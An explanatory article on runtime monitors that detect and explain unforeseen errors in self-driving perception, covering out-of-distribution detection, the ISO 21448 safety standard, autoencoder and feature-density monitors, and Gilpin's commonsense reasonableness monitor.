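# Detecting and explaining self-driving errors that no one has seen before

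## What counts as an error no one has seen before

In a self-driving car, software does some or all of the driving. Much of that software is built with machine learning. Engineers gather many driving scenes, people label the pedestrians, vehicles and signs in them, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. The model tends to work on scenes that resemble the ones collected, but roads also produce scenes that the collection lacks. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car about to collide with another road user, which a dataset of real driving is unlikely to contain. For this reason researchers have built runtime monitors, which check a driving system while it operates and flag outputs or situations that should not be trusted. After an alarm, the car can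 carry out a fallback, a safe manoeuvre such as slowing or pulling over.

A monitor that recognises only the errors its designers already know about is of little help when something new happens. In the abstract of a 2021 talk, *Explaining Errors in Autonomous Driving*, the computer scientist Leilani Gilpin describes a monitor that uses commonsense knowledge to recognise when a driving scenario makes no sense and to explain why, "even if it has not seen that error before". Her doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020), made a similar claim about new "circumstances". New circumstances are different from new errors, because a car can make a familiar kind of mistake on an unfamiliar road, or a new kind on a street it drives every day. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on what counts as an error, and on what "seen"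 can mean for a program.

### The parts of a driving system and where a monitor attaches

Driving software works in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with pulses of laser light) supply the raw data. Perception turns the data into objects with positions and labels, for instance a box around a pedestrian. The next stage estimates what each object could do. Wörmann and colleagues call this stage situation interpretation, and many engineers call it prediction. Planning chooses a route and a path through the traffic, and control works the steering, throttle and brakes. Each stage uses the output of earlier ones, so a wrong label in perception can affect how the car brakes.

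A monitor can attach at almost any point in this chain, and the choice limits what it can catch. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) discusses monitors that are each attached to a single neural network and usually work from its internal features. Gilpin puts a "reasonableness monitor" around every subsystem to check its output against commonsense facts and rules, and adds a component to settle disagreements between subsystems. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that doesn't use the system's internals. It samples the camera twice a second, turns the image into text and asks a language model whether anything in the scene could mislead the vehicle. At the far end of the chain, the monitor in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*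 (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) compares how the vehicle moved with the action that the scene required.

### Errors, failures and strange inputs

Gilpin takes her two basic terms, "error" and "failure", from the software engineering literature. An error is an incorrect internal state, while a failure is incorrect behaviour that has consequences and that an observer outside the system could notice. If perception labels a parked van as a bus for half a second, but the planner leaves the same gap it would have left for a van, the system has made a harmless error. If the car stops in the middle of an intersection for no reason, it has failed.

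Other terms describe the input rather than the system's response to it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that the process behind the training data would rarely or never produce. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes OOD data in terms of test conditions that differ from those in the training data. Heavy snow is OOD for a pedestrian detector whose training images all show dry summer streets. The boundary is vague, since no exact amount of snow makes an image OOD. Guérin and colleagues even hold that only the training data themselves are unambiguously inside the distribution.

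They prefer a different target for monitors. An input is out-of-model-scope when the monitored model's output on it is wrong. In symbols, let *f*(*x*) be the model's output for an input *x*, and Ω(*x*) the correct answer. The scope of the model is then

*D* = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) }

and a perfect monitor raises an alarm on every input outside *D* and on no other. Scope belongs to a particular model: swap in a different network and *D* changes, even if both networks learned from the same images.

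An input can be OOD or out-of-model-scope without being both. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) gives the example of an automatic emergency braking system that mistakes a highway road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Road signs are common on highways, so a monitor that measures only how unusual an image is would have no basis for flagging the error. The snowy street described earlier would be OOD but within the model's scope if the detector still found every pedestrian on it, and an alarm would then only cause a needless stop.

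A semantic anomaly is a scene in which familiar objects appear in a combination or context that changes what they mean for driving. The standard example is a stop sign printed on a roadside billboard. Tesla cars have braked for such signs on real roads. Any driving dataset contains many stop signs and billboards, and Elhafsi and colleagues point out that even a perception model that estimated its own uncertainty perfectly could detect the sign without flagging the image as out-of-distribution (OOD).

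This case also strains the distinction between error and failure. The vehicle has failed because it brakes where it should not, but it is unclear which subsystem made the error. Perception reported a stop sign, which the billboard does show, and the planner responded correctly to that report. Elhafsi and colleagues conclude that such cases resist blaming any single component. The perception model is right if the correct answer is "stop sign" but wrong if it is "sign that binds this vehicle", so whether the billboard is out-of-model-scope depends on what one writes into Ω. When Elhafsi and colleagues later scored their monitor on perception errors, they used only the ordinary scenes to avoid having to decide this. Sinha and colleagues would judge the competence of the whole robot instead of one model, and it is hard to see an alternative for semantic anomalies.

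### Four senses of "without prior examples"

Programs do not see errors, so "has not seen that error before" needs a more literal reading. It can mean at least four things about a monitor:

- Its designers trained it on no labelled instance of the error.
- Nobody wrote a rule for the error.
- If the monitor uses a language model, the prompt (the text of instructions that the model receives) contains no example of the error.
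- The text on which that language model was trained nowhere mentions the error.

Elhafsi and colleagues built their monitor on text-davinci-003, a language model from OpenAI, and tested it on simulated scenes with a stop sign on a billboard. They did not train or fine-tune the model for the task, so they used no labelled examples of such billboards. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a monitor that also works without labelled anomalies. It uses observations of ordinary stop signs and traffic lights to recognise when a new observation contains an anomaly.

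It is harder to say whether anyone wrote a rule. In Elhafsi and colleagues' design, an object detector first turns each image into a list of phrases. The researchers wrote the vocabulary by hand, pairing objects with descriptions of where they are. One of the possible phrases was "Image of a stop sign on a billboard". No rule marked such a sign as irrelevant, but without the researchers' wording the language model would have received a plain "stop sign" with nothing odd about it. The researchers observe that the verdict often depends on qualifications of this kind.

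The prompt contained three worked examples: a cyclist on the sidewalk, a car on the road, and a pedestrian with a bright green balloon. It classed the balloon as an anomaly because the vehicle might mistake it for a green light. None of the examples includes a billboard, so the monitor passes the test of detecting billboards without prior examples. But the balloon, like the billboard, is a harmless object that a car could mistake for a traffic signal, and Elhafsi and colleagues found that the model's reasons often stayed close to those in the examples. A worked example also doesn't guarantee success. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that also had an example in its prompt, classed a billboard stop sign as normal and described it as a safety reminder. The paper suggests more targeted prompt examples, among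 other remedies. These might well work, but if they included billboards, the monitor would no longer be detecting billboards without prior examples.

The incidents were already public. Elhafsi and colleagues cite a news article about a Tesla confused by traffic lights on a truck and an online video about the billboard. Outsiders can hardly establish whether text-davinci-003 had learned from a description of either. The researchers chose a language model because its training text covers so much of human experience, but that breadth also makes it difficult to show that any given mishap was absent from the text.

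It makes sense, then, to reserve the phrase "without prior examples" for a monitor that had no training instance, rule or prompt example for the error type, and to treat the language model's training text as a separate source of doubt. Gilpin's claim mostly concerns rules. Her reasonableness monitors use rules and a store of commonsense facts, so the test is whether the rule that catches an error was general or written with that error in mind. The more broadly a type is defined, the fewer errors count as new. For example, a stop sign on a bus shelter poster is a new error if the known type is "sign on a billboard", but not if it is "picture of a sign".

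### How ISO 21448 treats unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, a standard for carmakers, addresses the same problem. An older series, ISO 26262, covers hazards from faults in a car's electric and electronic systems, such as a random hardware failure. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which ISO defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can lie in the specification, as when nobody listed an uncommon road sign among those the car must handle, or in performance, as when a sensor's range is too short. When a triggering condition in the scene activates the insufficiency, the vehicle behaves hazardously and harm may follow. In the emergency braking example, the insufficiency is the perception algorithm's low accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever led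 the system to misidentify the road sign. ISO notes that both kinds of insufficiency can be unknown at a given point in the system's life.

The standard divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Area 3, which contains the unknown hazardous scenarios, is the relevant one here. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) summarises what a manufacturer must do. For known hazardous scenarios, the manufacturer must test the components and the integrated vehicle. For unknown ones, it must show that the residual risk, which is the risk left after all safety measures, meets a criterion fixed in advance. The recommended methods for this include exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. After release, the manufacturer must keep monitoring vehicles in the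 field.

So the standard does not require a list of the unknown scenarios, which would be a contradiction in terms. It requires a bound on how often they do harm. Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's own example, needless braking by an emergency braking system. The benchmark is the average distance that human drivers cover between rear-end collisions,

*B* = *M* / *A*

where *M* is the distance that all vehicles travel in a year and *A* the number of rear-end collisions in that year. The calculation then assumes that needless braking events are independent of one another and occur at a constant average rate (a Poisson distribution). Under that assumption the chance of driving a distance *d* without a single event, if the true rate is one per *B*, is e^(−*d*/*B*). This drops to 5% when *d* is about three times *B*. To claim with 95% confidence that a system does no worse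 than one event per 100 million kilometres, a manufacturer would have to drive some 300 million kilometres without one. Betschinske and colleagues note that the same kind of derivation gives infeasible targets for higher levels of automation, and none of the shortcuts they reviewed could fully replace road testing.

Even a completed programme of this kind yields a rate but does not identify the scenarios. Gilpin says that testing every failure mode is impossible. One reason is that semantic anomalies arise from combinations, which multiply quickly. With 200 kinds of object and 20 places to put them, there are 4,000 placements and nearly eight million ways to choose two of those placements for one scene. Simulation covers more of these combinations than driving does. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that generates layouts in a game engine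 and flags an area 3 scenario whenever a layout leads the navigation software to violate a safety boundary. Each such discovery turns an unknown scenario into a known one, but the search can find only scenarios that the generator can produce.

A runtime monitor is one way to handle the errors that remain. The definition of fallback in ISO 21448 already allows for one, because it lets the driver or the automated system respond after an insufficiency or a potentially hazardous behaviour is detected. This wording may change, since in October 2025 ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision.

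### Measuring a monitor

Adejumo and colleagues tested their monitor on 235 generated video clips, only some of which showed appropriate driving. The counts below are calculated from the rates they published.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous clips | 85 | 25 | 110 |
| Normal clips | 15 | 110 | 125 |

Recall is the share of real anomalies that the monitor flags, here 85 of 110, or 0.773. Specificity is the share of normal cases that it leaves unflagged, here 110 of 125, or 0.880, so the false-alarm rate is 0.120. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it classifies correctly, here 83.0%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and specificity, about 0.826. A simpler monitor in the same study had a recall of 0.536 and a specificity of 0.928, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.732. It raised six fewer false alarms but missed 26 more anomalies.

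Balanced accuracy matters because anomalies on real roads are rare. In 10,000 clips with ten anomalies among them, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate, with a recall of zero and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. But balanced accuracy doesn't show what share of a monitor's alarms are false. At the rates in the table, a monitor would flag seven or eight of those ten anomalies and raise about 1,200 false alarms, roughly 150 for every true one. Guérin and colleagues treat a missed error as a threat to safety and a false alarm as a reduction in availability, the readiness of the system to do its job. A car that pulled over at every one of these alarms would have very little availability.

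What a figure means also depends on how anomalies are defined and how detections and false alarms are counted. The definition matters because a monitor can be perfect at spotting OOD inputs and still miss many errors, as Guérin and colleagues found. On counting, Elhafsi and colleagues record a detection if their monitor raises an alarm at any moment while the anomaly is in view, but they count false alarms moment by moment. This is a reasonable way to score a warning system, but it inflates recall. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 10% of moments would have a specificity of 0.9, yet it would detect 65% of anomalies by chance if each stayed in view for ten moments, or five seconds at two checks a second.

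### Justification and explanation

None of these measures assesses the reasons a monitor gives. Gilpin defines a justification as a description of whether something is right or reasonable. An explanation is a justification that also describes the causes, context or consequences of an error, a failure or a stable state, and it answers a "why" question. "A stop sign on a billboard does not apply to traffic" justifies rejecting the planner's decision to stop. To explain the stop, one would have to add that perception reported the printed sign as a real one and that the planner cannot distinguish the two. In Gilpin's design, the monitor around a single subsystem produces the justification, and the architecture connecting the subsystems produces the explanation.

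An alarm can be correct while its justification is wrong. In one test in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, GPT-4o correctly classed a truck carrying a traffic light as an anomaly, but the reason it gave was that the truck was out of alignment. It mentioned the traffic light only to note that the light's colour was impossible to determine. That clip would still count as a success in a table like the one above.

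## Camera images unlike the training data: monitors that measure distance

The most common way to detect errors without examples of them is to fit a monitor to normal driving alone. Engineers take images of normal driving, usually the driving model's training images, and fit a second model to them. On the road, this second model scores each new image by its distance from the normal ones, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A distance-based monitor like this also needs no hand-written rules for errors.

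Monitors can measure an image's distance from the training data in several ways. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) lists monitors that model the distribution of the inputs directly, measure distances between a network's internal features, use the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, or use a classifier trained only on normal data.

### Reconstruction error and the choice of threshold

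An autoencoder is a neural network in two halves. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from them. Training adjusts both halves until the rebuilt images resemble the originals. For an image *x* with *n* pixel values and its rebuilt version *x̂*, the reconstruction error is the mean squared difference:

*E*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)²

An autoencoder trained only on sunny roads becomes good at rebuilding sunny roads. It rebuilds a snow-covered road badly, so the error is high.

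SelfOracle, which Andrea Stocco and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies this idea to driving. Its best version compresses each camera image to just two numbers. To set the threshold, SelfOracle computes the errors on normal laps in a simulator, averages them over short windows of time, and fits a Gamma distribution (a standard curve for positive quantities) to the results. The threshold γ is the value that 95% of normal windows should stay below. If *s*(*x*) is the score, this choice fixes the false-alarm rate:

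P( *s*(*x*) > γ | *x* is normal ) = 0.05

Recall is a different probability, P( *s*(*x*) > γ | *x* is anomalous ). It depends on how the scores of anomalies are distributed, and the engineers had no anomalies to estimate that from. Recall is 100% if every anomaly scores above γ, but only 5%, the same as for random alarms, if anomalies have the same distribution of scores as normal images. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* also cites a proof that in a number of settings no method can reliably learn to detect OOD inputs.

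*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) measured how much recall can vary at a single nominal false-alarm rate. DAVE-2, an Nvidia network that turns a camera image into a steering angle, drove 71 laps in a simulator and left the track 349 times. Some laps had extreme weather and darkness, and others had milder rain, fog or snow. In a third group, the weather was sunny but the network was faulty because the researchers had deliberately corrupted its training, for instance with wrong labels. With its threshold at the 95% mark, SelfOracle predicted 71% of the failures in extreme conditions and 88% of those in milder weather, but only 24% of the failures of faulty networks.

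The figure is low because the images on the sunny laps were normal and the fault lay in the network that processed them. In one case the car missed a right-hand bend and drove straight on. SelfOracle's error rose above the threshold only after the car had left the road and the camera view no longer looked like a road, which was too late for an alarm to help. For the faulty networks, SelfOracle's recall three seconds before the failure was 3%.

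A 5% false-alarm rate also means frequent false alarms. The windows in this experiment lasted one second, so a monitor would flag about three seconds of every minute of normal driving. That rate holds only while normal driving resembles the laps used to set the threshold. A sunny street in a new town may score high even if the car can handle it.

Stocco and colleagues' own monitor, ThirdEye, also learns only from normal driving, but it examines how the network responds to the image. It builds an attention map by estimating how much the steering angle would change if each pixel changed slightly, then averaging the estimates over 20 copies of the image with random noise added. On a normal stretch, the map is bright along the edges of the lane, but shortly before a failure much of the brightness may be scattered over the background. The version that tracked how quickly the map changed predicted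 100% of the failures in extreme conditions, 96% in milder weather and 100% with faulty networks.

These figures are much better than SelfOracle's, though part of the gap comes from summarising each window by its highest score instead of its average. That change raised SelfOracle's recall on the faulty networks from 24% to 74%. Also, only 44% of the warnings from this version of ThirdEye were correct. The study used one simulator and one simple driving network that only steered. Still, it suggests that a monitor can catch more errors by checking whether the network is behaving normally than by checking whether the image is normal.

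### Mahalanobis distance in a network's features

Pixels are a poor basis for comparing images. Two photographs of the same street taken a metre apart differ in nearly every pixel. Many monitors therefore compare features, which are the numbers that a network computes inside its layers on the way to an output. As Guérin and colleagues recount, researchers proposed in 2018 to fit Gaussian distributions (bell curves in many dimensions) to these features and to score a new input by its Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far a feature vector *f* lies from the mean μ of the normal data, in units that take account of how the normal data spread:

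*D*(*f*)² = (*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)

The matrix Σ is the covariance, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

Suppose a network had only two features. Over the normal images each has mean 0 and variance 1, and they tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. For a new image with features (*a*, *b*) the formula then reduces to

*D*² = (*a*² − 1.6*ab* + *b*²) / 0.36

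An image with features (2, 2) and one with features (2, −2) are both 2.83 units from the mean in ordinary distance. But the formula gives *D*² = 1.6/0.36 ≈ 4.4 for (2, 2) and 14.4/0.36 = 40 for (2, −2). The second image is much stranger because the two features usually rise and fall together in normal data. If the normal features follow a Gaussian distribution, 5% of normal images have a *D*² above 5.99. With the threshold set there, only the image at (2, −2) sets off the alarm.

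Suppose that a stop sign on a billboard produces the features (0.5, 0.5), because the network responds to it much as it responds to any stop sign. Its *D*² is 0.28, so any threshold low enough to flag it would also flag about 87% of normal images. The distance can't detect a difference that the features don't capture, and training a network to find stop signs is unlikely to produce a feature that separates printed ones from real ones.

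Mahalanobis distance is cheap to compute and remains a common yardstick, against which researchers have also tested a language model.

### Density in the features of a pretrained vision model

One remedy is to take the features from a different network. Vision foundation models are large networks trained on broad collections of images, many of them unrelated to driving, so they may have features that a driving network lacks. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most thorough test of this idea on road scenes. It compares four such models on 12 datasets, with five ways of scoring the features.

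The monitor passes every training image from Cityscapes, a collection of city street scenes, through the pretrained model, which turns each image into a vector of several hundred numbers. It then estimates the density of these vectors, meaning how closely packed they are around each point in the feature space. A new image gets a low normality score if its vector falls where the training vectors are sparse. The monitor doesn't need access to the driving software, so a carmaker could use it with perception models whose internals are secret.

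The simplest density model would be a single Gaussian, and in that case the logarithm of the density is just −*D*²/2 plus a constant, so the method reduces to Mahalanobis distance. A Gaussian mixture adds several such bells together, which suits data that form separate clusters. The most flexible option in the study was a normalizing flow, a neural network *g* that bends and stretches the feature space until the normal vectors form one round, standard bell. Since *g* can be run backwards, the density at any original vector *f* follows exactly:

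*p*(*f*) = *N*( *g*(*f*); 0, *I* ) · |det *J*(*f*)|

The first factor is the height of the standard bell curve at the transformed point. The second factor, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives of *g*, corrects for how much *g* stretches the space around *f*. If *g* spreads the neighbourhood of *f* over twice its volume, the density there halves, and multiplying by two restores it.

Keser and colleagues report the fraction of unusual images a monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones. Subtracting this fraction from one gives the recall at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows this recall for one foundation model, Grounding DINO with its larger backbone, and two of the density models.

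| Unusual images | Recall, Gaussian mixture | Recall, normalizing flow |
|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 68% | 84% |
| Artificial objects inserted into Cityscapes images | 42% | 98% |
| Light artificial fog | 21% | 64% |
| Heavy artificial fog | 83% | 100% |
| Real night scenes | 90% | 98% |
| Real snow | 76% | 96% |
| Real rain | 40% | 65% |

Recall in the table ranges from 21% to 100%, all at the same false-alarm rate. The normalizing flow beats older methods by a wide margin. A score based on the strength of a segmentation network's outputs had a recall of 3% on real obstacles, which is worse than chance. A method based on the network's gradients had a recall of 94% on artificial fog and 57% on real obstacles, but only 6% on the inserted objects.

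The best figures are higher than a carmaker should expect in practice. No single combination was best on every test. On real rain, a version of CLIP, another foundation model, reached 78%, while Grounding DINO reached 65%. An engineer would need unusual images to test the combinations on before choosing one to install. The 98% for inserted objects may also be partly due to traces that the image generator left around them, since recall on real obstacles was lower. The recall of 64% in light fog casts doubt on Keser and colleagues' claim that the method reliably detects subtle changes.

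The monitor may also depend on prior examples. Its density model learns only from normal images, but an earlier version of the paper by Keser and colleagues describes setting the threshold with a few normal and a few unusual samples. A carmaker who did the same would be using some prior examples, though only to choose one number. The foundation models raise the same doubt as a language model's training text. Keser and colleagues chose models that had not been trained on the test data, but the vast range of pictures used to train such a model probably includes most kinds of object that could lie on a road.

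*AD4AD* (2026) widens the comparison to eight visual anomaly detectors of a type better known from factory inspection and medical imaging. Such benchmarks measure whether a monitor spots unusual images. Keser and colleagues also tested whether their monitor's score predicts mistakes. They trained a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image with a class such as road or pedestrian, on Cityscapes and tested it on street scenes from India. They scored the network by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area, then averaging over the classes. It scored 43.6% on all the Indian images and 49.4% on the quarter that the monitor rated most similar to Cityscapes. The monitor did pick out easier images, but discarding the other three quarters raised the score by less than six points, so unfamiliarity and error were only loosely related.

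### Why a good OOD score can give a false impression of safety

Guérin and colleagues argue for judging monitors by the model's errors, based on experiments that measure how loose this relation can be. They paired each of three standard collections of small images (two of everyday objects and animals, and one of house numbers) with nine sets of unusual images. Three sets contained objects outside the network's classes, three contained normal test images that the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are images altered slightly to fool the network. With two network architectures, this made 54 scenarios.

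They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which nobody has, by using their knowledge of which set each image came from. In more than half of the scenarios with new objects, it missed over 7% of the network's errors. It did worse on altered images and adversarial attacks. The errors it missed were those in which the network misclassified an image of a familiar type.

The share of errors that an OOD detector catches also depends on the mix of images. Suppose a network misclassifies 5% of familiar images and every image of an unknown object. In a test with 10,000 images of each type, it makes 10,500 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of them, or 95%. In a test with 10,000 familiar images and only 100 images of unknown objects, the network makes 600 errors and the detector catches 100, or 17%. The detector's OOD recall is 100% in both tests. Unknown objects are rare on most roads,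 so the second test is closer to real driving.

A perfect OOD detector also rejects correct outputs. In one example from Guérin and colleagues, brightening the images lowered the network's accuracy by about 13 points, but the network still classified more than 80% of them correctly. If those images count as OOD, at least four in five of the alarms they trigger are needless. Judging monitors by OOD detection can also lead to a poor choice of monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, including one based on Mahalanobis distance, and the ranking by OOD detection differed from the ranking by error detection. A monitor that draws boxes around the normal features had the highest recall for errors, which was not apparent from the OOD ranking.

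These experiments are limited by their use of small images and simple classification. Evidence from driving supports their findings, at least on needless alarms. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) reports driving policies that used features from vision foundation models and successfully completed between 84% and 88.5% of OOD scenarios. If a monitor had flagged every one of those scenarios, most of its alarms would have been needless. Better driving models make this problem worse because they can handle more of the scenes that a distance-based monitor would flag.

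Later work has mostly accepted the objection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, scores monitors against the model's errors, as Guérin and colleagues did. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes OOD detection as at best "a rough proxy for actual model errors".

Other researchers still measure distance from the training data but tie it to errors. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, the controller is designed to tolerate perception errors up to a fixed size, and an OOD detector predicts when an error will exceed it. An unusual image then matters only if it is likely to cause an error larger than the controller can tolerate. This is a sensible way to reduce needless alarms, but it does little for errors on ordinary images. *Mechanistic Interpretability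 for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), which concerns aircraft, redefines out-of-model-scope inputs as those that fail to activate the meaningful internal features on which the network is known to rely. This could expose images that look valid but yield a confident output for the wrong reasons.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares a density score like the one described above with monitors trained directly on a planner's errors, such as collisions and deviations from the correct path. Training on errors gives a monitor the right target but loses the main advantage of distance-based monitors, which is that they need no examples of errors.

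### Comparing two models on ordinary scenes

A monitor can look for errors directly without using examples of them. In *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Bogdoll (2025) runs two models that each identify which points in a lidar scan belong to moving objects, then looks for contradictions between their results.

One model learned from earlier scans that people had labelled, and the other learned without labels by predicting where each point would be in the next scan. Bogdoll subtracts the car's own motion from these predictions, groups the points into clusters, and counts a cluster as moving if its median speed is above 1.1 metres per second, roughly walking speed. He expects the two models to make different mistakes because they learned from different aspects of the data. When they disagree, at least one must be wrong,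 and a person looks at the scene to decide which.

Bogdoll checked the results by hand on 20,350 scans of regular driving around Karlsruhe. The models disagreed on about 5% of the points. Many of the disagreements came from clear mistakes by the model trained on labels, which classified walking pedestrians and a moving cyclist as static, and a parked car as moving. It repeatedly had trouble at red lights and with cars parked directly ahead. The model trained without labels had trouble in other situations, including speed bumps, turns and fast oncoming traffic on highways.

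According to the dissertation's abstract, the method reveals model failures "most often in seemingly normal situations". This fits the argument of Guérin and colleagues, but it is a judgement from inspection, and the relevant chapter gives no count to support it. Ordinary scenes are so common that the claim can be true even though the models disagreed on 26% to 30% of the points in three sets of scenes with labelled anomalies, such as unfamiliar objects on the road. If one scene in a hundred contained an anomaly, and the models disagreed on 30% of the points in those scenes and 5% in ordinary ones, the ordinary scenes would still supply about 94% of all disagreements. Some of the disagreement in the anomalous scenes probably also came from different lidar sensors and unfamiliar places.

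Bogdoll tested disagreement as a detector of strange objects and found that it worked poorly. It flagged about 26% of the anomalous points, and only about 13% of the points it flagged were anomalous. So in both lidar data and camera images, the scenes where models err only partly overlap with the scenes that look strange.

The method misses an error when both models make it, because there is then no contradiction to find. This happened in rare cases, such as when both models classified two walking pedestrians as standing still. Bogdoll uses the method to search recorded drives for failures, with a person as the final judge, so it is not yet a monitor that could trigger a fallback.

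### Where the image is unusual

Most of these monitors can explain very little. A density score is one number for the whole image. If Keser and colleagues' monitor flags a snowy street with a mattress on it, an engineer can't tell from the score whether the cause was the snow, the mattress or a dirty camera lens. With a Mahalanobis distance, the engineer could work out which features contributed most, but those features are unlabeled columns of numbers.

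Some designs are better at showing where in the image the problem is. An autoencoder's error can be displayed pixel by pixel to highlight the parts it rebuilt badly. ThirdEye's attention maps show which pixels influenced the steering, which helps an engineer see that the network was responding to the background, but not why. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) presents a method that maps unknown objects on the road. The method looks for patches that a pretrained segmentation model does not confidently recognise as road, then uses depth estimates to discard smooth areas that only look odd.

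A map of this kind can mark a patch of road as unusual, but it cannot identify the patch as a mattress, predict whether it will move, or show why the car should stop. It is not a justification by Gilpin's definition because it does not describe what makes the scene unreasonable. For the stop sign on a billboard, a map could at most highlight the billboard. To reject the sign, a monitor would also need the fact that pictures of signs do not direct traffic, which a model of normal images does not represent explicitly.

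## A mailbox crossing the street: checking perception against commonsense rules

Leilani Gilpin's reasonableness monitor stores everyday facts explicitly. It takes a sentence like those an image-captioning system produces, not the image itself, and checks whether the sentence describes something that could happen. Gilpin's main example is "a mailbox crossing the street". Mailboxes can't move on their own, so the perception system has probably made an error. It may have mistaken a person for a mailbox, or a stationary mailbox for a moving one.

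The idea dates from 2018, when Gilpin's *Reasonableness Monitors* proposed that each part of a machine should be able to explain its neighbours' behaviour, given the goal they share. If a part can't explain what a neighbour is doing, that is evidence that the neighbour has failed or been tampered with, or that communication between the parts has broken down. Such a monitor doesn't need a list of possible failures, because it raises an alarm whenever a part can't find an explanation.

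### From a sentence to a verdict

The monitor first parses the sentence by tagging each word with its part of speech and then grouping the words into phrases. The sentence must contain at least a verb and a subject, and the monitor treats the subject as the actor.

English has thousands of verbs, far too many to write rules for one by one. Gilpin therefore reduces each verb to one of a few primitive acts, an idea she took from Roger Schank, a researcher in artificial intelligence. In 1972 Schank proposed a way to represent the meaning of sentences that doesn't depend on any particular language, with a small set of basic acts in place of verbs. Gilpin uses five physical acts:

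- MOVE: something changes its location or moves a part of its body.
- PROPEL: something strikes another thing or applies a force to it.
- GRASP: something takes hold of another thing.
- INGEST: something takes another thing into itself.
- EXPEL: something pushes another thing out of itself.

Schank had separate acts for changing location and for moving a body part. Gilpin merged them because she had trouble finding links the monitor could use to classify a verb as one or the other.

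These links come from ConceptNet, a free network of everyday knowledge. It connects words and short phrases with labelled links, as in "dog IsA animal". An early version held 1.6 million assertions, according to Liu (2004). To classify a verb, the monitor follows IsA links from it towards a few anchor words that Gilpin chose for each act, and picks the closest anchor. The anchors for MOVE are "move", "action" and "go", and those for PROPEL are "propel" and "hit". She chose some anchors to suit the network. For example, she added "eat" and "drink" because ConceptNet had very few links for "ingest".

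The monitor then uses ConceptNet to place the actor and the thing acted on in broad categories, and checks both against a table of constraints. These are the main categories:

| Category | Acts it can perform | Acts it can undergo |
|---|---|---|
| Person | All five | GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Animal | All five | All except EXPEL |
| Vehicle | All five | MOVE, PROPEL |
| Object | GRASP | All except EXPEL |
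| Plant | None | All except EXPEL |
| Weather | PROPEL | None |
| Place | None | None |

Vehicles have their own category because Gilpin assumes that a human controls them, so they can move while other objects can't. If the actor or the thing acted on breaks a constraint, the monitor rejects the description. Whether or not it rejects the description, it writes a justification from the facts it used. For a laptop that moves, the justification begins, "A laptop is an object that cannot move on its own."

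### Four descriptions

Suppose the monitor receives the description "A mailbox crosses the street." ConceptNet links "cross" to MOVE and "mailbox" to the category of objects. An object can't perform MOVE, so the monitor rejects the description.

*A mailbox crosses the street in a hurricane.* The monitor treats "in a hurricane" as context and classifies a hurricane as extreme weather. Since an outside force can move a mailbox, the monitor changes the act from MOVE to PROPEL and accepts the description. But according to the table, an object can't perform PROPEL either, so the verdict makes sense only if the hurricane is the actor and the mailbox is the thing it pushes.

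Besides ConceptNet, this example used a set of conditions that Gilpin listed by hand (hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods) that can explain an otherwise impossible event. The monitor's only evidence of a hurricane is the same sentence that reports the mailbox crossing the street. If a perception system wrongly reported both, the monitor would miss the mailbox error because of the false hurricane.

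In the description "A man pushes the wind," "pushes" becomes PROPEL, an action a person can perform. But wind belongs to none of the categories of things that can be propelled, so the monitor rejects the description.

The monitor accepts "A hamburger crosses the street" with the justification "A hamburger is an animal that can move on its own." ConceptNet links hamburger to food and food to animal, and the monitor followed both links. Gilpin calls the judgement wrong but the reasoning sound. A logician would call the reasoning valid but unsound, because the conclusion follows from a false premise.

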